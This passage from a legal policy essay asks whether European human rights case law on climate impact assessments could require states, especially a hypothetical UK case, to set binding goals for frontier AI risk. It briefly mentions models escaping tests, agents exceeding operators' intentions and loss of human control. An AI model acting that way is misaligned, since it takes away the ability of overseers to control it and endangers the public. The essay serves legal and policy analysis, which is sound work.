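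This bears on the European Union's approach, which leaves each developer to set its own criteria for acceptable risk. In the Norwegian case, the Court did not object in principle to oil companies preparing the assessments themselves. It regarded their legal duty to use relevant, up-to-date and sufficient information as an important safeguard against bad faith. But it also required an assessment "at the level of the public authorities" of whether a project was compatible with the state's climate duties. By analogy, a state could let a developer measure the risk but would have to decide for itself whether the risk was acceptable. If the EU's AI Office can reject a developer's criteria as too lax, and does so when necessary, the system may survive review. If officials only check that the developer has written criteria, a court could fairly conclude that the state has handed over a decision it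 should have made itself.

### The duty to assess before authorising

*Greenpeace Nordic* is the Court's most detailed statement on how a state should decide whether to approve a dangerous project whose main effects lie in the future. Paragraph 318 requires an "adequate, timely and comprehensive" environmental impact assessment before the state authorises a potentially dangerous activity that could expose people to serious effects of climate change. The assessors must act in good faith and use the best available science.

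Paragraph 319 sets three minimum requirements for oil and gas projects. The assessment must quantify the expected greenhouse gas emissions, including those from burning the fuel at home and abroad. Public authorities must assess whether the project is compatible with the state's duties under national and international law. They must also consult an informed public "when all options are still open" and preventing the pollution at source is still realistic.

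Norway makes these decisions in three stages. It first opens an area of sea to the industry, after a general assessment and a public consultation. It then grants licences. *The Consequences of Insufficient EIA in Europe* (Svendsen and Johansen, 2026) explains that a licence gives companies the exclusive right to explore and drill in an area, but they may not start production until the ministry approves a plan for developing the field. The plan, which is the third stage, must include an assessment of the particular project.

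The environmental groups complained that Norway had reached the second stage in 2016 without assessing the emissions from oil that other countries would burn. The Court agreed that the process had not been fully comprehensive. It also rejected the idea that the need for further permits before extraction makes exploration harmless, because in Norway nobody can extract oil without exploring first. It examined the complaint even though the companies had by then given up all ten licences.

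The Court still found no violation, because Norway could make up for the omission at the third stage. A company with a licence has no legitimate expectation that the ministry will approve its plan. Norway's Supreme Court had said in 2020 that the authorities must refuse approval if climate and environmental considerations required it at the time. The EFTA Court, which interprets European single-market law for Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein, had ruled that national courts must eliminate the unlawful consequences of an incomplete assessment. The Norwegian government had also given an official assurance that it would assess combustion emissions whenever it considered a new plan.

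Critics mostly welcomed the duty but objected to how the Court applied it. Heri and Jamali argue that the Court turned a duty to prevent harm into a duty to correct it afterwards, and that it risks normalising a logic of "fix it later". By the last stage, they note, companies have already located the oil and are ready to extract it. In Verfassungsblog's *Procedural Rights in Climate Cases Before the ECtHR* (2026), Lumerding and Maurer find the outcome hard to reconcile with the Court's own insistence on early consultation, and with older cases such as *Taşkın v. Turkey* in which it wanted authorities to evaluate serious long-term risks at the outset. León Roubaud and Quaedvlieg, in *Greenpeace Nordic*, are less critical. They expect the new requirements to lead to fewer permits but think that such late consultation weakens public participation. Even on the losing side, the head of Young Friends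 of the Earth Norway called the judgment "a quantum leap for climate accountability" in Greenpeace's *European human rights court sets climate limits for the oil industry*.

Both the Court and its critics could cite later events in Norway. The Norwegian energy ministry acknowledges that officials did not assess combustion emissions at the third stage until the autumn of 2021 (Energidepartementet 2026). About two weeks after the Strasbourg judgment, a Norwegian appeal court invalidated the plans for three North Sea fields. It found that the state had not adequately assessed the fields' combustion emissions, cumulative effects or compatibility with the remaining carbon budgets.

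Norway's Supreme Court upheld that result on 13 November 2026. Eleven judges sat instead of the usual five, according to Little, Pedersen and colleagues, in *Campaigners hail landmark Norway ruling against oil licences*. But the ruling did not stop production. Two of the three fields were already operating, Drugmand (2026) reports in *Norway's Top Court Invalidates Approvals Of Offshore Oil Fields*. The oil companies were not parties to the case, and the ministry may be able to reissue the permits after a proper assessment.

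Defenders of the Strasbourg judgment can say that national judges caught the error at exactly the stage on which the Court had relied, but critics can reply that companies had by then built the platforms and begun to sell the oil. For AI, the critics' point is the more important one, because some mistakes with a frontier model might leave no later stage at which to correct them.

### An impact assessment for frontier AI

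The Court wrote paragraph 318 for climate change and has not applied it to software. It relied partly on the gravity and irreversibility of the risks and on precaution, which a claimant could also invoke for AI. But it also relied on its environmental case law and on recent climate rulings by other international courts. Völkerrechtsblog's *Fast tracking and fundamental rights* reads the judgment as applying to large-scale energy projects in general, which goes beyond oil, but such projects are still very different from AI. If the Court did extend the duty to AI, it might take the following form.

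| Question | Oil and gas | Frontier AI, by analogy |
|---|---|---|
| Who assesses? | The company, then public authorities | The developer, with outside testers checking its work and a regulator deciding |
| When? | Before the state approves extraction, at the latest | In outline before training, and in full before release |
| What do they quantify? | Emissions, including from fuel burned abroad | Dangerous abilities, failures of safeguards and likely misuse, including abroad |
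| What do they compare it with? | National and international climate duties | The state's protective goal, if it has one |
| What do they publish? | Enough for an informed consultation | Methods, main results and reasons, without instructions for causing harm |

The developer would have to do much of the testing, because it has the model and the staff who understand it. But the developer also has an interest in choosing tests the model will pass. Outside testers with the same access could repeat a sample of the tests and add some the developer did not expect.

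Timing is the hardest part of the analogy. Training a model is a little like exploring for oil, since the company learns what it has only by doing it. But undiscovered oil does no harm, so Norway could postpone the full assessment without physical danger. A model could cause harm before anyone releases it, if thieves copy it or it escapes from a test. An assessment just before release would come in time for most misuse by customers, but might come too late for theft or loss of control.

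Developers cannot test a model before it exists, but they could forecast its abilities from smaller models and from the amount of computation they plan to use, and describe how they will secure it. The Norwegian authorities had made similar estimates for undiscovered oil. Norway's Supreme Court dismissed them as too uncertain, but the Strasbourg Court cited them as evidence of the link between exploration and extraction. A forecast before training also fits the requirement to consult people while all options are open, because the company can still decide not to train the model. Once it has spent heavily on training, it will press hard for permission to sell the model.

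Without a single unit like the tonne, assessors would have to measure several narrower things. They could give two groups of volunteers the same harmless laboratory task, let only one group use the model, and compare how many in each group succeed. They could also count how many of 1,000 attempts to bypass the model's safeguards succeed. Assessors should not present either figure as a probability of catastrophe, but both would let a regulator see whether the next model is more dangerous than the last.

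Norway could not ignore the emissions from its oil just because foreigners would burn it. Similarly, a state could require a developer to consider how customers in other countries might use its model or change it through further training. European law also forbids authorities to assess each project's emissions while disregarding the total. Applied to AI, the same rule would stop a company from dividing a major advance into ten updates and calling each too small to assess.

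The Court held in *Greenpeace Nordic* that affected people have a right to information about a planned activity's environmental effects, whether or not the danger later occurs. An AI regulator could not publish everything, since a detailed account of how a model helps make a pathogen would be dangerous. It could publish how the testers worked, what they concluded and why it approved the model anyway, and let independent experts with security clearance review the rest.

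### Can procedure do the work of a goal?

Reviewing only the state's procedure has advantages when states have not agreed on an acceptable level of AI risk. Judges can check whether an assessment took place, whether it left out an obvious danger and whether the minister read it, without deciding how much risk is too much. That would avoid most of Judge Eicke's worry about judges who lack technical expertise. A procedural duty can also have real consequences. In the Norwegian litigation, the government lost the approvals for three oil fields because it had omitted one category of emissions.

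Procedural requirements might even help to establish a goal. Each time a regulator publishes an assessment of a model and approves it, the regulator reveals a level of risk it was prepared to accept. After a few decisions, a claimant could ask why the regulator approved a model more dangerous than one it had refused.

The objection is that the procedure in *Greenpeace Nordic* depends on a goal. The authorities must compare the project with the state's climate duties, and Norway already had climate goals in law. An AI regulator without a goal would have nothing to compare the results with. It could commission an excellent assessment, learn that a model has a 5% chance of causing a disaster, publish the figure, approve the model, and still have followed every step. Faults in procedure are also easy to repair. Offshore Engineer's *Norway's Top Court Invalidates Three Offshore Oilfield Approvals*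 (2026) reports that the government argued in that case that it could correct any shortcoming and let production continue.

A court can therefore do much of its review, but not all of it, by examining the state's procedure. This works well against a government that has not assessed the danger, but poorly against one that understands the danger and is unconcerned. To review an unconcerned government, a court must also rely on the state's duty to set and justify a goal, however lax that goal may turn out to be.

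Many states also have no approval step at which an assessment could be required. Norway has to approve every oil field, so the Court could require an assessment "before authorising" one. In much of Europe a company needs no permission to train a frontier model, so a government could say it had nothing to assess. If that defence succeeded, the states that regulate least would have the fewest obligations.

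A claimant would argue that under *Öneryıldız* the missing permit is itself the violation, but this works only if the Court accepts that training a model is a dangerous activity. She could also look for decisions the state does take, such as planning permission for a data centre, a grant of time on a public supercomputer or a contract to use the model in hospitals. An official who handles a planning application normally asks about noise, water and electricity, and may have no legal power to ask what the computers will train. If the model is built in California, the European state may have no planning decision to make, and the assessment would have to come when the company wants to sell the model in that state.

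## A worked case: the United Kingdom

Suppose a British association argues that the United Kingdom has failed to protect life because Parliament has set no binding goal for the risk from frontier AI. The case is hypothetical, but the British laws, officials and documents in it are real and are described as of early December 2026. No court is known to have decided a claim like this, so the rulings predicted here are guesses, some better supported by case law than others.

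### What Britain has done so far

OpenAI and Anthropic have offices in London, where Google DeepMind is based. In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee nevertheless treats most leading developers as beyond the UK's jurisdictional reach because their headquarters are in the United States or China.

The government's experts work at the AI Security Institute (AISI), which it founded in 2023. AISI tests models, researches safeguards and advises ministers. It has no statutory powers, so it can examine a new model before release only if the developer agrees. The Commons committee says companies need not report incidents to AISI, or act when AISI thinks a model is less safe than they do. No other British regulator can test a model before release or block its release.

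On 7 September 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, gave Parliament an *Artificial intelligence update* (2026). He described several incidents in which AI agents had gone beyond what their operators intended, including some that AISI had reported. His update lists no frontier AI bill. A day later, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported that ministers would not support Labour MP Alex Sobel's bill to ban superintelligent AI, but were exploring narrower measures on national security.

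Sobel also chairs Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, which published *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) on 14 September. The committee called for a comprehensive AI bill and a new regulator, and the government had two months to respond. Most of the report concerns discrimination, privacy and legal remedies, but a few recommendations directly address catastrophic risk. According to Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI*, the members want Parliament to ban the development of very powerful systems that may escape human control, and to require developers of powerful models to submit new ones to AISI.

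Ministers have since spent money and made plans, but they have not proposed a binding limit on frontier models. In October, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) found the government struggling to agree how far rules should go and which risks they should cover. The autumn budget gave AISI another £120 million, according to techUK's *Budget Bytes*. On 30 November the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, told MPs that humans must always retain control over AI systems. He wants the G20 countries to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI in 2027, when Britain chairs the group. His plans, set out in 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, include only one bill, on cyber security, which deals with how well essential services defend themselves and not with what a frontier model may do.

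Burnham also had AISI publish a letter that it had sent him the day before. The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reports that AISI wrote of current safety techniques that "there is no reliable evidence they will be adequate for substantially more capable systems". In court, both sides would quote AISI's statement that it was "highly uncertain" but believed AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it.

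### Who could sue?

Under Article 34 of the Convention, only someone who claims to be a victim of a violation can complain to the European Court of Human Rights. The Court does not hear complaints from people who merely think a law is bad for the public.

In paragraph 487 of KlimaSeniorinnen, the Court set two conditions for individual applicants. An applicant must have a high intensity of exposure to the harmful effects of climate change and a pressing need for individual protection because the state has not taken reasonable measures to reduce the harm. The Court called this threshold "especially high", and the four Swiss women who applied in their own names did not meet it.

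An individual would find it even harder to meet those conditions in a case about loss of control, because an AI catastrophe would threaten everyone in Britain roughly equally. A case about misuse would have slightly better prospects. A dialysis patient could show that she was unusually exposed if an AI-assisted attack had already disabled her hospital's computers. But her case would probably depend on the hospital's cyber defences, and the judges could decide it without considering whether Britain needs a national goal for frontier AI.

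The Court made it easier for associations to bring a claim. Under paragraph 502, an association must be lawfully established in the country or have standing to act there. It must be dedicated to defending the human rights of its members or other affected people, including against climate change. It must also be genuinely qualified to represent people whose lives, health or well-being climate change threatens. It does not have to show that any of those people could have sued alone.

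Suppose the imaginary association has 4,000 members, publishes its accounts and has a constitution that commits it to protecting people from dangerous AI. It would meet all the conditions if the Court were willing to apply them to AI as it does to climate change. The Court justified the rule partly by the need to share burdens fairly between generations and the difficulty some people have making themselves heard in politics. The association would argue that both reasons also apply to AI, which might prevent later generations from existing.

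The government would cite *Cannavacciuolo*, in which the Court refused to extend the rule to associations complaining about toxic waste. The association could reasonably reply that people who lived near the Italian dumps could sue in their own names, whereas if associations cannot sue over loss of control, perhaps nobody can. But the association would then come close to admitting that it is making a general complaint on behalf of the public, which Article 34 excludes. The Court would most likely declare the claim inadmissible. This is the best-founded prediction here, because the Court has recently refused a similar extension.

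The association would also have to try the British courts first, and it would probably lose there too. The Human Rights Act 1998, which lets people rely on Convention rights in Britain, uses the same definition of a victim. Section 6(6) also prevents anyone from challenging a failure to put a bill before Parliament, so a judge could not rule that ministers had acted unlawfully by not proposing an AI law. The association could argue in Strasbourg that Britain had given it no effective remedy, but a ruling might take years, as the Swiss association won more than seven years after its first petition. The Court would probably judge whatever law Britain had by the time it ruled.

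If the Court did hear the case, the result would depend heavily on what Parliament had written into law. The rulings in the table apply only if the association establishes standing.

| British law | Freedom in setting the goal | What the judges would mainly examine | Likeliest ruling |
|---|---|---|---|
| No stated goal | Wide on the level, perhaps little on whether to have a goal | Whether Britain has a binding framework at all | No violation on today's facts, but a narrow one if nothing changes for years |
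| A qualitative goal | Wide | Whether the goal has a definition, a plan and a review date | No violation if it has all three |
| A numerical limit that Britain misses | Mostly irrelevant, since Parliament has chosen the level | Why ministers did not enforce the limit | Violation, if the breach is serious and long |

### No stated goal

The association would do better to rely on existing British commitments than to invent a goal of its own. It would cite Prime Minister Burnham's principle that humans must always retain control, and the Seoul statement of 2024, in which British ministers acknowledged the need to prevent misuse and misalignment. The government would reply that Burnham was proposing an international agreement, not announcing a rule for Britain. A court would probably accept that the state has outlined a protective goal, the outcome goal that was the strongest candidate, but has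 not turned it into a national target. The government would struggle to deny that the target is missing, because the Commons committee put the lack of defined harms and risk thresholds first in its list of ten weaknesses in British policy.

AISI's letter would be the association's best evidence that the state has little freedom to leave the gap open. Like the expert report in *Öneryıldız*, it shows what the authorities knew. It also comes from the state's own specialists, and the Prime Minister read part of it to MPs. Narayan told Parliament that AISI had reported in May that the length of the cyber tasks models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024. This helps to show urgency, but only for cyber ability.

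The government would point to the words "highly uncertain". It would add that Convention states have not agreed on an acceptable level of AI risk, and that Britain has signed but not ratified the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI. It could also say that it has taken seriously its duty to investigate. WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* reports that AISI's annual budget is about eight times that of its American counterpart.

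This research satisfies the duty to find out about a danger, which Italy had neglected, but it also means the government could not plead ignorance. Closing AISI to avoid unwelcome findings would leave the government in a worse position. On the most natural reading of paragraph 543, the Court would give Britain a wide margin in choosing the level of protection. It is much less certain whether the Court would require Britain to adopt a goal at all.

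The government would then argue that AI brings economic benefits. The Commons committee cites OECD estimates that AI could add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year to British labour productivity growth, which the committee equates to up to £38 billion in extra annual output. The association would answer that these figures cover the use of AI throughout the economy, not the value of the next frontier model. It could also quote the committee's view that people will not adopt AI widely unless they trust it. Judges who follow *Hatton* would not demand an exact figure, but ministers in that case had at least set a limit on noise, and Britain has set no limit for frontier AI. The government could therefore use the benefits to defend a lax goal more easily than to excuse having no goal.

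On national security, ministers could argue that publishing thresholds would show attackers which abilities nobody was checking for, and that new legal duties might make companies less willing to cooperate. Ministers value that cooperation, which according to techUK includes up to £200 million in credits and model access that OpenAI and Anthropic are contributing to a new government programme on AI and biosecurity. The association would reply that the state is coming to depend on companies it ought to supervise. It would add that the government published AISI's letter the day after receiving it, so secrecy had not prevented open discussion of the danger. The wide margin in *Big Brother Watch* would probably be little help to a government that had set no safety limit for products on public sale.

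Britain is most open to legal challenge on its choice of means. Ministers rely on what Narayan called "robust regulation at the point of use" in the Commons in May, according to Westminster Brief. A hospital that uses a model to diagnose patients therefore has to follow medical safety rules, but the company that trained the model may face no rules on catastrophic risk. The association would say that this leaves a gap where loss of control could begin. It would rely on *Öneryıldız* more than on the duty to assess a project before authorising it, because nobody in Britain has to authorise a model.

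The government would reply, correctly, that the association could not get the Court to order Sobel's ban or the Joint Committee's system of prior approval. It would also say that it cannot control what companies train in California. That is a good defence to a complaint about training abroad, but not to one about Google DeepMind's work in London or the sale of American models to British customers.

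On the facts of December 2026, the Court would probably find no violation. The association would struggle to prove a "real and imminent" risk to life when the state's own experts are so unsure, and judges would hesitate to rule against a government a few weeks after it received the experts' warning. If Britain still had only voluntary arrangements in 2032, and AISI had repeated the warning every year, the Court could well find a violation, perhaps a narrow one based on the lack of a binding framework, without saying how much risk the framework should allow. The prediction for 2032 is little better than a guess.

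### A qualitative goal in statute

Now suppose Parliament passes a law that requires developers to keep frontier models "under effective human control" and a minister to publish a plan for achieving this and review it every two years. The association could no longer complain that Britain has no goal. It would have to argue that the goal is too vague or the plan too weak, and the government would have a wide margin on both points.

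The word "effective" would cause most of the legal difficulty. If the minister defined it, for instance by requiring developers to show that they can shut a model down within a minute, and published the evidence for that choice, the Court would almost certainly find no violation. If it remained undefined for several years, the law would have a gap much like the one Switzerland left after 2024.

Sobel's bill shows how hard it is to draft such a goal. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* explains that the bill defines superintelligent AI by its results, as a system capable of causing serious damage to the country's security. Everyone could recognise such a system after it had caused the damage, but until then developers and regulators would argue about what it was capable of, and a judge would have no obvious way to decide between them. The bill's power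 to restrict "precursors" of superintelligence might help, but only if someone specified what counts as a precursor.

A statute would make a bigger difference in the British courts than in Strasbourg. In an ordinary judicial review, a group that wants a judge to enforce an Act of Parliament needs only a "sufficient interest" in the matter, which campaigners often have. It does not have to be a victim or rely on human rights. In 2022, for example, environmental groups persuaded the High Court that the government's net zero strategy was unlawful under the Climate Change Act 2008, because the minister had approved it without knowing how much individual policies would contribute to meeting the carbon budget. The imaginary association could similarly challenge a plan that did not explain how each measure would keep models under control. But the judge in the climate case could compare the strategy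 with a number. "Effective human control" does not set a numerical target, so the association might win a better plan without gaining any more protection.

### A numerical limit that Britain misses

Suppose instead that Parliament sets a limit based on tests. From January 2029, no company may offer a model in Britain if more than 1 in 1,000 of AISI's standard attempts to get help with a biological weapon succeed. AISI makes 10,000 attempts on a popular model and 40 succeed, which is four times the limit. The minister knows the result but lets the company keep selling the model for 18 months.

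How wide a margin the state has in setting the goal now hardly matters, because Parliament has already chosen a level of safety and the association is not asking judges to choose one. The government has to defend its failure to enforce the limit as a choice of means. It might say that hospitals depended on the model, that the company was working on a repair, and that withdrawing the model suddenly would have led to deaths. Those reasons could justify a few weeks' delay or an exemption for the hospitals, but they would not easily justify 18 months of sales to the general public.

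The association would probably win this case in Britain. In a 2015 case brought by the environmental group ClientEarth, the UK Supreme Court ordered ministers to draw up new air quality plans after the country had exceeded legal limits on nitrogen dioxide for years. Those limits came from European Union law, but a British judge could also enforce a limit set by a British statute.

If the case did reach Strasbourg, the Court could measure the state against its own rule, as it did with Switzerland's 2020 target and Turkey's regulations on rubbish tips. It might excuse a country that set itself an unusually strict limit and exceeded it slightly. But it would probably find a violation in a long and knowing breach on this scale, if it accepted that the association could sue.

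The government could still avoid liability by asking Parliament to raise the limit to 5 in 1,000, a decision on which it would again have a wide margin. It would be even easier never to set a number. A government that commits itself to nothing is harder to sue than one that sets a strict limit and misses it, so its lawyers may well advise ministers to keep their promises vague. A duty to have a goal would reduce the advantage of being vague.

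### How France differs

A claimant could not accuse France of having no binding rules, because the EU's AI Act already applies to companies that offer general-purpose models there, including Mistral AI. She would have to argue that the rules are inadequate, mainly because each developer sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, so her case would resemble the British one with a qualitative goal. France would answer that it cannot correct this alone, since the European Commission supervises these developers and EU members have limited freedom to add their own conditions for selling a model. In *Bosphorus v. Ireland* (2005) the Strasbourg Court presumed that a state complies with the Convention when it carries out EU obligations that leave it no choice, unless the protection of rights is manifestly deficient. The claimant could reply that France did have choices, because it helped to negotiate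 the Act and keeps its own powers over national security. She could not sue the EU itself in Strasbourg, because it is not a party to the Convention. Her claim against France would probably fail even if the Court agreed to hear it. Britain would not have France's excuse, because the UK Parliament can set a goal for frontier AI at any time.
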